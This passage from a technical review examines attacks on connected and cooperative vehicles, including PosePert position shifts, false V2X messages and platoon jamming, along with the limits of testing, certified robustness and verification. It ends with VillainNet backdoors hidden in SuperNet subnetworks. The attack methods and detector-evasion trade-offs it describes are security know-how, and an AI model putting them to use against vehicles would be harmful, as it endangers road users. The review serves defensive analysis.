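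The timing of errors also matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 60 of 600 frames, scattered at random, a tracker can bridge most of the gaps. A detector that misses only 12 frames, all in a row, would have a lower miss rate, but at 10 frames per second a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 18 m without detecting the pedestrian.

### Half a metre per frame

Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed PosePert, an attack that exploits the steps after perception. Earlier attacks on shared perception inserted or removed whole objects, while PosePert slightly shifts where an existing car appears to be. In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane appears to drift into the victim's path, so the victim brakes for no reason. In a "move-out" attack, a real obstacle appears to be out of the way.

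As in most earlier attacks, the attacker is an insider with full (white-box) knowledge of the perception model. The attack also assumes a modular driving stack like the one described above. The study did not cover systems in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands.

The first tests used single frames and random shifts of 0.5 to 2 m. An attack counted as successful if the detected box overlapped the chosen false position by more than 0.5. The abstract reports a success rate of over 90%, but only two of the three models tested on the simulated OPV2V data reached it, V2VNet (94.0%) and CoBEVT (93.3%). The rate for the third, AttFusion, was 75.0% on OPV2V and 76.0% on the real recordings of V2X-Real. With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.7, the rates fell to between 34% and 57%.

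In the next tests, Zhang, Zhang and Mao attacked three frames in a row, keeping the false position within 0.5 m of the true one. They ran the victim's tracking and prediction on 102 situations from OPV2V and 45 from V2X-Real. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted path of the neighbouring car came within 3 m of the victim. The table gives the share of dangerous cases for three levels of attacker knowledge about the victim's predictor.

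| Model and data | Attacker knows the predictor | Attacker can query it | Attacker plans with a different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

In the last column, the victim used another predictor, Trajectron++. This column fits the stated threat model best, because the attacker is assumed to know nothing about the victim's predictor. Surprisingly, it also contains the highest value. Trajectron++ passes more of the noise in the observed positions on to its forecasts.

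According to the abstract, the attack triggers safety-critical behaviour, such as unnecessary hard braking, in "up to 50% of scenarios". This is the highest value in the table, and it counts forecasts that would probably make driving software brake. No car braked in these tests, because they replayed recorded traffic. On real recordings, at most five of 45 cases (11.1%) were dangerous. One likely reason is that the cars in these recordings were farther apart. Without an attack, the closest predicted distance averaged about 7 m, compared with 4.6 m in OPV2V.

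The introduction also mentions an average deviation of up to 10 m in the predicted path, but this seems to be the attacker's goal, since the median deviation achieved was about 3 m. Shifts of half a metre typically led to 1.4 m of accumulated tracking error, which the predictor enlarged to 3 to 5 m. The average closest distance fell by less than a metre in every row of the table, so the attack left many cases almost unchanged and made a minority much worse. The cases also favoured the attacker, because the target in OPV2V was only 4.8 m from the victim on average. The 102 cases came from just 13 driving scenarios.

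### Braking for nothing and braking too late

In a closed-loop test, the victim car can react, so each of its decisions changes what its sensors measure next. Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran such a test in the CARLA simulator with two connected cars, the victim and the attacker.

The move-in attack made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases. The victim lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. The move-out attack used a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the victim's lane. In 4 of 10 cases the victim braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. Some runs ended in collisions, including two at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

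These runs show that a shift of half a metre can cause false or late braking, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95% for false braking and from 12% to 74% for late braking. The victim drove at only about 22 km/h, and there was no honest third car whose data could contradict the attacker's. On some roads where the attack had worked, the victim did not brake when the researchers repeated the run.

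The attacks that failed did so at different stages. In one replayed case, the tracking filter absorbed almost all of the shift. In one simulated case, the false lane change got through perception and prediction, but it was far enough ahead that the planner did not react. In another, the attacker altered only every other frame, and the blocking vehicle reappeared in the lane in the unaltered frames.

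Closed-loop tests can also miss the effects of slow computation. *SafeCoop* (2025) scores collaborative driving under attack on 32 critical CARLA scenarios, using measures such as collisions, route completion and elapsed time. Its simulator waits for every model to finish before advancing time, so a model that takes three seconds per frame would drive as well as a fast one. The PosePert runs also used CARLA's synchronous mode. An attack that overloads the victim's computer could therefore look harmless in such tests.

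### Detecting a small shift

Earlier defences mostly miss PosePert. Zhang, Zhang and Mao set each defence to flag 5% of clean cases, so a detector that guessed at random would also catch 5% of attacks. With shifts of at most half a metre, CAD caught 5 to 13%, and LUCIA and MADE caught 4 to 9%. ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5% even in the single-frame tests, where the shifts were larger. CAD caught about half or more of those larger shifts on OPV2V, because a car shifted by a metre or two clearly enters space that other vehicles report as free.

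The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, looks at individual objects instead of the whole scene:

1. It selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the victim's planned route.
2. For each of these, it compares the fused detection with what the victim detects alone, and continues only if the two disagree.
3. It cuts out the part of every vehicle's feature map around the object and measures how far these pieces differ. A large difference raises an alarm.

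Restricting the comparison to one object makes the attack stand out three to nine times as strongly. PoseGuard caught 58 to 84% of the half-metre attacks on OPV2V and 49 to 53% on V2X-Real. The abstract's comparison of 80% with 11% comes from only one setting, AttFusion on OPV2V with an attacker who knows the predictor.

PoseGuard relies on the attacker having to send unusually strong features to outweigh the honest vehicles. Its third step mostly detects these features. A simpler version of the attack without this amplification still succeeded in 42 to 68% of single frames on OPV2V, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15% of those attempts. On V2X-Real, it succeeded in 58% of cases, with a detection rate of 9%. An adaptive attacker would probably accept a lower success rate in exchange for rarely being detected. Zhang, Zhang and Mao acknowledge this trade-off and write that PoseGuard is "not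 an assured cure".

PoseGuard also raised an alarm in all 22 CARLA runs, but this result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If 5% of clean checks raise an alarm and errors are independent, 20 checks of one harmless object have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The second step should remove many of these false alarms, but the single-frame comparison used only the third step.

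### From a false message to a second car

Awareness messages can have similar effects even without shared perception. Gaber and colleagues' simulation follows a false message from its sender through the receiving car's decision and movement to the effect on traffic. It records what each vehicle did and what it reported, which command an application selected, how close vehicles came to colliding, and whether they collided. A detection score doesn't measure these consequences, so it counts a false message that causes a crash the same as one that nobody acts on.

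The tests simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 honest vehicles adjusted their speed to the messages they received. The attacks fell into nine groups, including false speeds, invented vehicles and message flooding.

In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. The car behind it, which was almost at a standstill, accelerated towards a target speed of 18 m/s and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. Over the whole hour, there were 105 collisions with false speed and motion data, compared with 66 without an attack. Flooding produced twice as many attacker messages as most other attacks but only 65 collisions, so the number of false messages is a poor measure of the harm.

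The other groups of attacks led to between 60 and 76 collisions. If collisions happened independently, a count of 66 would vary by about 8 from run to run by chance, so only the speed attacks clearly stand out. Collision counts also leave out near misses. With false vehicle dimensions, the number of collisions stayed at 66, but encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision rose from 794 to 861. With only one run per case, that increase could also be due to chance.

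In another sequence, an error reached a vehicle that never acted on a false message. A stationary attacker claimed to be accelerating, and honest car A started to move in response. Car A truthfully reported its own movement. About a second after the false claim, car B received this report and started to move too. No misbehaviour detector in car B could have found anything wrong with A's message, because it was authentic and true.

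The absolute numbers should not be applied to real roads, because Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds and switched off message security. They also disabled the simulator's safe-speed check while the reacting cars followed radio-based commands, which probably explains the 66 collisions even without an attack. A real car with radar would probably have stopped behind the stationary sender.

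### Disturbances that grow along a platoon

The reaction can spread further in a platoon, whether its cars keep their distance by radio or only with their own sensors. String stability requires that a disturbance not grow as it passes from car to car. If $X_i(\omega)$ is the size of the speed variation of car $i$ at frequency $\omega$, the condition is

$$|X_i(\omega)| \le |X_{i-1}(\omega)| \quad \text{for every } \omega \text{ and every follower } i.$$

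Even a small violation can make a car further back stop. Suppose the first car slows by 11.7 km/h because of a false lane change, as in the CARLA runs, and each car behind it reacts 10% more strongly than the one ahead. The seventh follower would have to slow by $11.7 \times 1.1^7 \approx 23$ km/h. If it had been travelling at 22 km/h, it would stop completely, although nobody sent it false data. If each car reacted 10% less strongly than the one ahead, the seventh follower would slow by only 5.6 km/h.

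Some cruise controls on the market amplify disturbances. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) fitted models to tests of commercial cars and used them to simulate eight identical cars in a row. In the simulations, an initial speed change of 6 mph grew from one car to the next. These systems used no radio, so disturbances can grow without an attacker or a network.

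A test with a short platoon can miss a disturbance that grows in a longer one. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) simulated 15 cars that followed a recorded braking manoeuvre. At the shortest distance setting, the disturbance grew. At the longest setting, it first shrank but began to grow again in platoons of more than about 30 cars, so a test with 15 cars would have passed the system at that setting. A plausible reason is that sudden braking contains both fast variations, which shrink from car to car, and slow ones, which grow. For example, if a fast variation of size 1 shrinks by 20% per car and a slow one of size 0.2 grows by 5% per car, together they can reach 0.45 after 15 cars and 1.4 after 40.

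Radio messages allow smaller gaps because a car learns of braking ahead before its sensors can measure it, but the platoon then depends on those messages. An attacker can jam the channel without credentials. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) describes an earlier study of a drone that flies above the platoon and jams its radio. Under jamming, the cooperating cars needed a time gap of 1.7 seconds (51 m at 30 m/s) to be string stable, compared with 2.2 seconds (66 m) for cars that used no messages. A platoon driving much closer together when the jamming started would lose string stability until its gaps had widened. The attack worked best near the front, where more cars follow.

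False data can be harder to notice than missing data. In *Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons*, Eslami and Pirani (2025) analyse an attacker who alters the messages between vehicles. Each car checks whether its position fits the positions its neighbours report. Under certain conditions, the attacker can lead the platoon along a path they choose while the mismatch in every car's check shrinks to zero, because the cars are checking against false reports. The result is theoretical, and the controller's design limits which attacks are possible.

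Proofs of string stability usually leave such cases out. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proves string stability for a platoon that is not under attack. When false data is injected, it proves only that the errors stay within a bound, and they could still grow from car to car within that bound. *Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for string stability with a learned controller, but they treat the platoon as a linear system, which leaves out the limits and delays of real engines and brakes.

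### Learners that change one another's conditions

Vehicles can also affect one another through the resources they share. Suppose two cars learn by trial and error which of two radio channels to use. While the second car uses channel A 10% of the time, the first finds that A works in 90% of attempts and learns to prefer it. If the second car then learns to use A 80% of the time, A works for the first car in only 20% of attempts. What the first car learned is now wrong, even though the road and the radio haven't changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

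*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learning algorithms in simulations of up to 16 links between cars sharing four channels on a highway. On its scale, random choices score 0 and a strong reference method scores 1. With 16 links and a fixed arrangement of vehicles, algorithms based on independent Q-learning scored 0.84. These algorithms reuse stored experience, which goes out of date as the other learners change. *Spectrum Sharing in Vehicular Networks Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied an older remedy to vehicles, marking each stored sample with the stage of training it came from. PPO, which learns only from recent experience and limits how much each update changes its behavior, scored 0.99 to 1.00 without such marks.

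In this benchmark, the varied arrangements of vehicles that movement creates were a far bigger problem than the other learners. When the algorithms had to handle many arrangements, including new ones, the average score with 16 links fell from 0.92 to 0.33, and the best algorithm reached only 0.59. The best score rose to 0.81 when each vehicle received only local information, perhaps because there were fewer details of particular arrangements to memorise. But the vehicles had trained together with the same algorithm. On a real road, they could encounter another manufacturer's controller that behaves differently from any in their training.

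An attacker can mislead a learned allocator without tampering with its model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) studies a system that uses the delays vehicles report to learn which base stations should run services for nearby cars. The attacker steals the identities of legitimate vehicles and reports short delays when the real ones are long, which violates the system's assumption that feedback is honest.

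The test used recorded routes of 500 San Francisco taxis and a simulated network. The system rearranged its services 87 times on average without an attack, but only once or twice when half of the vehicles were under attack, because it detected no problem. Delays for the targeted vehicles rose by up to 90% when the attacker concentrated on particular services, and by up to 30% when it chose vehicles at random. Stealing half of all identities would be difficult, but stealing fewer also reduced the number of rearrangements. The poor placement of services also overloaded some stations, which could affect vehicles that the attacker had not targeted.

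Attackers may benefit from such manipulation. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) considers a group of cars that try to shorten their journeys by misleading traffic lights controlled by deep reinforcement learning.

### When the backup has the same weakness

Engineers often protect against failures by adding a second system. If each of two systems fails in one case out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together in one case out of a million:

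$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001.$$

If both fail because of the same weakness, they fail together once in 1,000 cases, and the second system adds nothing. Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Let $p$ be the failure rate of each system and $\beta$ the share of its failures that have a common cause. The chance that both fail is then about

$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the probability that both systems fail together is about one in 10,000, a hundred times what it would be if they failed independently. To get most of the benefit of the second system, engineers would have to bring $\beta$ below 0.1%, which would be very hard to demonstrate for two neural networks.

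Vehicles that share a model also share many causes of failure. Three neighbours that run the same detector may all mistake the same trailer for open road, and their agreement would look like confirmation. In a jointly trained fleet, the average failure rate may stay the same, but the cars tend to fail in the same situations. If 1,000 cars each fail in one situation out of 1,000, independent failures would affect about one car at a time, whereas a shared weakness can affect all of them in one situation and none in most others.

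Using different models in different vehicles gives less protection than one might hope. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in cooperative learning generally, the same small changes to the input often fool different policies trained for the same task. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested PosePert on a system that translates between different feature extractors. An attack prepared on one extractor succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a victim using a different one, compared with 73.3% when both used the same one. The translation step preserved the false position. Although the two vehicles had different networks, they shared a weakness because both relied on a neighbour's information about where objects were.

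### What absorbs an error

Sensors that measure the same thing in a different way offer better protection, because a false feature map cannot change what the victim's own radar measures. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) applies this idea to platoons. Each vehicle keeps its distance with its own sensors and uses radio messages only for an additional correction. In simulation, speed variations shrank along the platoon even without this correction, and the correction improved distance keeping. If the messages a vehicle receives are false, it loses some performance but can still follow the car ahead.

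Independent sensors can still fail together, for example when fog weakens both cameras and lidar. In PosePert, the victim vehicle's own sensors could have helped because the targets were close to it and often visible, but those sensors could not help with a hidden object.

Physical limits also restrict the damage. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) studies how the limits of engines and brakes restrict an attacker's influence, using a platoon as its example. Suppose a car's own sensors contradict a false warning after half a second. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it slows by 4 m/s in that time. If its software limits braking to 2 m/s² for unconfirmed warnings, it slows by 1 m/s, which is much easier for the car behind to handle.

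The same limit lengthens the stopping distance when the warning is true. From 15 m/s, full braking stops the car in 14 m. The car needs 19.5 m if it brakes gently for the first half second, and 21.6 m if it does not react at all during that time. Braking gently first is safer for a driver behind but more dangerous for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

How strongly a car passes on a disturbance also depends on whether it is electric or has a combustion engine. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, simulated six kinds of attack on cars with adaptive cruise control on a ring road. The electric cars varied less in speed and spacing than the combustion cars and recovered faster. The disturbance from the same false message could therefore fade out in one queue of cars and grow in another, and the mix in a queue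 changes at every junction.

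## What testing and formal verification can establish

No single test can cover every mix of cars on the road. Engineers can run more tests or try to prove mathematically that a system stays within certain limits. Either method can give a guarantee, but only for the conditions that the test or proof assumes.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It then gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a tester who has seen no failure can rule out this value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The largest failure rate that the tester cannot rule out is

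$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For example, 3,000 encounters without a collision show that the collision rate is at most about one in 1,000.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths caused by self-driving cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

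Testing the rates of more common events takes far less driving. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot show, before the cars go on sale, that they are safe in terms of deaths.

Larger fleets make the mileage less of an obstacle, since 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in five months. The assumptions behind the formula are harder to satisfy. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version gets only about 55 million miles. Driving that distance without a death rules out only death rates above 5.5 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. The manufacturer could add up the miles of several versions, but it would have to show separately that no update introduced a new fault.

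Traffic changes weaken the result in a similar way. Suppose a car has a connected neighbour during 4% of its test miles, and its networked functions can cause a death only then. The 275 million miles contain 11 million miles of relevant experience, which is compatible with up to 27 deaths per 100 million such miles. If connected neighbours are later present during 25% of all miles, the overall rate could be as high as 6.8 per 100 million miles, although the car and the test record are the same. (Ben-David's bound on errors in new data has the same weakness, because it also requires data from the new traffic.)

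The trials must also be independent. The 102 simulated cases used to test the half-metre attack PosePert came from only 13 driving scenarios. If a defence passed 102 independent cases, we could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate was at most 2.9%. Passing 13 independent cases would only support a limit of 21%. The limit for 102 related cases lies somewhere in between, and calculating it requires knowing how similar the cases are.

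Attackers are the biggest problem for evidence from random testing. If a detector fails on one input in a billion, three million random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing the fault. An attacker who finds that input can send it repeatedly, and the victim's detector will fail every time. Random testing measures reliability in ordinary traffic and gives almost no information about robustness.

### Neighbours multiply the cases

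Testers could instead list the situations that matter and try each one. Imagine a street divided into 20 cells. Each neighbour occupies one cell, runs one of three perception models, and has a link in one of four states: good, late, losing packets or broken. With $n$ neighbours, the number of situations is

$$\binom{20}{n} \times 12^n.$$

| Neighbours | Situations | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
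|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.24 seconds |
| 2 | 27,360 | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 3.9 billion | 45 days |
| 10 | $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ | about 360,000 years |

This count leaves out speeds, weather, pedestrians and everything an attacker might send.

Software testers often reduce the number of combinations by testing every pair of conditions together at least once, which may take only a few hundred tests here. That catches a fault that appears whenever a certain model receives data over a delayed link. But it can miss the worst failures in shared perception, which tend to need at least three conditions at once, such as a lorry that blocks the view, a pedestrian behind it and an attacker who is the only one able to see the pedestrian.

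Testers can also start with the most common situations. If the tested situations make up a share $c$ of all driving and the system never fails in them, the overall failure rate is at most $1-c$. Covering 99.9% of driving would still allow failures in up to one situation in 1,000. The share $c$ is itself an estimate from past traffic.

Another approach measures how much of the neural network the tests have exercised. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes tools that generate test cases until they reach a chosen level of coverage, on the idea that faults are less likely to go unnoticed in a more thoroughly exercised network. The simplest measure counts the neurons that at least one test has switched on. This can identify parts of a network that no test has exercised, but it gives little information about which combinations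 of neurons have been tested. A network of 100 neurons, each either on or off, can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns, but as few as two tests could show every neuron in both states.

### What each kind of test leaves out

| Method | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Any number of vehicles, attacks and crashes, with the true answer known | Sensor noise, radio effects and human behaviour that nobody programmed |
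| Digital twin | A simulation that live data keep in step with a real road | Whatever that road's sensors miss, and people's reactions to events that have not happened there |
| Recorded data | Real sensor noise and real traffic | Any reaction of the recorded vehicles to the system under test |
| Test track | Real cars, radios and brakes that affect one another | Dense traffic, other manufacturers' equipment, and most rare events |

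For a single junction, a digital twin may be the best of these. It can reproduce today's traffic and road works. But if the junction's camera cannot see behind a parked van, the twin will not include a pedestrian there unless the tester adds one.

The gap between simulation and reality also limits what a large number of simulated runs can prove. Let $g$ be the rate of real failures of a kind that the simulator cannot produce. After $n$ simulated runs without a failure, the real failure rate could still be about

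$$\frac{3}{n} + g,$$

even if the simulator gets everything else right. A billion runs reduce the first term to three in a billion and leave $g$ unchanged. To show that $g$ is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent real encounters without a failure. Those encounters would limit the total failure rate to the same level without any simulation. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures that engineers can fix than at proving that few remain.

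Engineers can use recorded data and test tracks to check whether the simulator was right about particular failures. If a simulated car brakes for a car that is not there, they can repeat the scene on a track with the same timing. If the real car doesn't brake, either the simulator was wrong or the track test missed a condition that mattered. Engineers often learn more from finding out which it was than from another thousand simulated runs.

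### Proofs for small changes

Certified robustness methods prove mathematically, rather than by sampling, that no input change within a stated set can alter a model's output. Adversarial training, which many engineers use to harden models, gives no such proof. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) explains the difference. An attack algorithm searches for the input change that causes the largest error, but it may miss the worst one. A certified method calculates an upper limit on the error that any change in the set can cause. If the strongest known attack causes an error of 2 and the proof gives a limit of 5, the worst-case error is between 2 and 5.

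Randomised smoothing is one of the most widely used ways to certify the robustness of a large model. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the majority vote. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original model. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap and each answer's share of the vote cannot change much.

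Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. With two possible answers, moving the input by a distance $r$ lowers the winning probability to no less than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The answer is safe as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

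$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. At a distance of 0.1, the correct answer would still get at least 81% of the votes.

More noise does not always give a larger radius. If the winning probability $p$ drops to 0.6 at $\sigma = 1$, the radius shrinks to 0.25. The tester also has to estimate $p$ from samples. If the model gives the same answer on all 100 noisy copies of the input, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.47 for $\sigma = 0.25$. If each run takes 27 milliseconds, 100 runs in sequence take 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 81 m. Processing several copies at once would shorten the delay.

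As *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) explains, the guarantee from Gaussian noise covers a ball around the input, measured by straight-line distance, and holds with high probability. If the input is a reported position in metres, a radius of 0.32 covers errors of up to 32 cm. An insider attacker can report a position 50 m from its true one, and the guarantee, though still mathematically correct, doesn't apply to that false message.

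Feature maps make the mismatch worse because small changes add up over many numbers. Changing each of 140,000 numbers by 0.001 moves the map by $0.001 \times \sqrt{140{,}000} = 0.37$, which is outside the certified ball. An attacker who changes 50 of the numbers by 1 each moves the map by about 7.1, or 22 times the radius. Certifying a radius that large at $p = 0.9$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 5.5, which would drown out feature values of around 1.

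Researchers have extended smoothing beyond such balls. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions for backdoors in federated learning, data poisoning, image rotations and shifts, and multi-agent reinforcement learning. It also notes that adapting the method to other kinds of attack can be challenging.

*COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine a vehicle's camera and lidar against physical changes such as rotation. For object detection, it calculates a lower bound on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Combining the sensors improved certified robustness to rotation by 53% compared with a single sensor. These physical changes are much closer to what happens on a road than tiny changes to the input are. But the certificates only cover ways a real scene can change, and a dishonest neighbour can send data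 that does not resemble a real scene.

### Proofs for a limited number of liars

To cover an insider, a certificate has to assume that some messages can change completely and limit how many. Most defences in shared perception are supported by experiments rather than such a proof. He and colleagues note that these defences largely rely on a single kind of evidence, such as the distance between feature maps. Li and colleagues' formula for ROBOSAC covers only the choice of partners and does not limit the error in the fused result.

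Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, prove something about the resulting action. Their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), works as follows:

1. During training, an agent learns to act on its own observations and a small random group of $k$ messages.
2. In use, it forms every possible group of $k$ messages from those it has received and calculates an action for each group.
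3. It takes the most common action or, for continuous quantities such as speed, the median.

If $m$ messages arrive and $C$ of them are malicious, the guarantee for the median requires that more than half of the groups contain no malicious message:

$$\binom{m-C}{k} > \frac12 \binom{m}{k}.$$

With nine messages and groups of two, there are 36 groups. Two attackers leave 21 clean groups, which is enough for a majority, but three leave only 15. The abstract's claim of robustness against any number of attackers below half holds when the group size $k$ is 1, where four of nine messages could be false. But an agent that uses one message at a time can combine less information, and in the experiments larger groups gave better results when there were no attackers. A car with one or two neighbours gets no protection at any group size.

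Under this condition, the chosen action always lies within the range of actions that honest messages suggest. In Sun and colleagues' example, if honest groups suggest 40 or 50 mph, 45 mph is also safe. But if some honest groups suggest steering left around an obstacle and others suggest steering right, the range includes driving straight into it.

The method also assumes that honest messages overlap enough to lead to similar decisions. Suppose that only one of nine honest neighbours can see a pedestrian behind a lorry. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 groups. The other 28 groups lead to a decision to drive on, so the median decision is also to drive on. No attacker is present, and the certificate is valid because honest messages led to this action, but the car drives on despite a warning it could get only through the network.

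Changing links can also break the guarantee. If two of the seven honest messages are lost and both false ones arrive, only 10 of the 21 remaining groups contain only honest messages. A single attacker with three valid pseudonym certificates can also exceed the limit of two.

The proof takes 36 runs of the model for nine messages and 190 runs for 20 messages. At 27 milliseconds each, 36 runs in sequence would take almost a second. An agent can use a random selection of groups instead, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

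Sun and colleagues tested the method on simple simulated tasks, such as nine agents searching for food on a flat surface and ten distributors managing stock. One or two attackers trained to do as much harm as possible hardly reduced the agents' rewards, in line with the theory. With three attackers, the method still did better than the alternatives. Adversarial training made agents no more robust than having no defence. These results support the proof for messages that overlap, but the tasks are far simpler than street traffic.

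### Checking a network exactly

Exact verification analyses the neural network itself. In many networks, each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If we know which neurons are on, meaning they receive positive numbers, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can find its largest and smallest output. Verification is difficult because different inputs switch on different neurons.

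Take a tiny suspicion score with two neurons,

$$s = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x),$$

for an input $x$ between −1 and 1. An engineer wants to prove that $s$ never exceeds 1.5. A quick method looks at each neuron separately, finds that each can reach 1, and concludes that $s$ could be as high as 2, so the proof fails. An exact method considers the two cases separately. If $x$ is positive, $s = x$, and if it is negative, $s = -x$. In both cases $s$ is at most 1, and the claim is true.

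With $m$ neurons that could each be on or off, there are up to $2^m$ cases, or more than a billion for 30 neurons. Verification programs first calculate which neurons cannot change state within the given set of inputs, then split only the rest into cases. This helps most when the set is small. In 2018, Huang and colleagues wrote that verification either worked on small networks or gave approximate limits. Tools have improved since then, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method keeps computing time from growing very rapidly in the worst case. Silva and Najafirad describe the same trade-off between exact solutions and model size.

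Formal verification is therefore more practical for the parts of a vehicular network that use small models. Ghiro and colleagues' misbehaviour detector has about 39,000 parameters, whereas a 43 MB model like the one for road conditions has about 11 million if each takes four bytes. The detector is the more realistic candidate, but it randomly switches off part of its network in each of its ten runs, and a proof would have to cover that randomness too.

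A verifier also normally needs a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbours reporting to a car changes. Suppose that a car brakes when the average of its neighbours' reports exceeds 0.4, where 0 means a clear road and 1 means an obstacle. If the road is clear and one of three neighbours falsely reports an obstacle, the average is 0.33 and the car drives on. If one of two neighbours does so, the average is 0.5 and the car brakes, so a proof that one false report cannot make the car brake when it has three neighbours does not hold when it has two.

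Engineers could prove each case separately. With three manufacturers' models and up to ten neighbours, whose order doesn't matter, there are 285 combinations. If one manufacturer updates its model, they have to repeat 220 of the proofs. Each proof also covers only a certain set of inputs, so the total number needed is far higher. A simpler fusion rule may be easier to prove safe for any number of neighbours, though it would be somewhat less accurate.

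The hardest part of formal verification is often stating the property to be proved. It is easy to write a formula for "the verdict does not change if the reported speed changes by 1 m/s", but hard to write one for "the car detects every pedestrian", because nobody can specify formally which of all possible feature maps contain a pedestrian.

### A model that changes with the weather

Some models can change which network they run, which adds to the number of cases to test. A SuperNet is a large neural network made up of many smaller subnetworks that share its parameters. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork in a storm, when it drives slowly anyway, and a faster one in sunshine. One SuperNet can contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks. Testing each of that many once, at 1,000 tests a second, would take more than 300 million years.

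*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli et al., ACM CCS 2025) showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a chosen subnetwork. The attacker needs to know the network's structure and its rule for switching between subnetworks, and must be able to tamper with the training, for instance as an insider or as the supplier of a pretrained model. Tests of the subnetwork used in sunshine might then find nothing, while the one used in storms misreads any traffic sign with a certain mark.

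With ordinary poisoning, the backdoor appeared in all of 1,000 randomly chosen subnetworks, so one test was enough to find it. With *VillainNet*, it was detectable in only 4 to 67 subnetworks per 1,000. A tester would need to check 66 random subnetworks on average to find it, and an average of 250 in the hardest case. To be 95% sure of finding it in the hardest case, a tester needs to check about 750, by the same $3/n$ rule as before.

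Even these numbers probably overstate a tester's chance of detection. Oygenblik and colleagues counted a subnetwork as detectable if it responded to the attacker's mark more often than a clean one did, by a statistical threshold. In the hardest case, the most affected of the 1,000 subnetworks responded only 11% of the time. A real tester wouldn't know what the mark looks like and could easily miss such an infrequent response.

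The abstract gives the backdoor's success rate as about 99%, but the rate ranged from 75% to 99.9% across the targeted subnetworks. In one experiment the backdoor leaked into the largest subnetwork, where it worked 72% of the time. The tests did not involve vehicles. They used two types of SuperNet and two datasets of small images, one of which contained German traffic signs.

Georgia Tech writes in a press release that checking a system for such a backdoor takes 66 times more computing power and is not feasible. Testing 66 subnetworks seems feasible for a carmaker. The more serious problem is that finding no backdoor in 66 subnetworks doesn't prove that the others have none.

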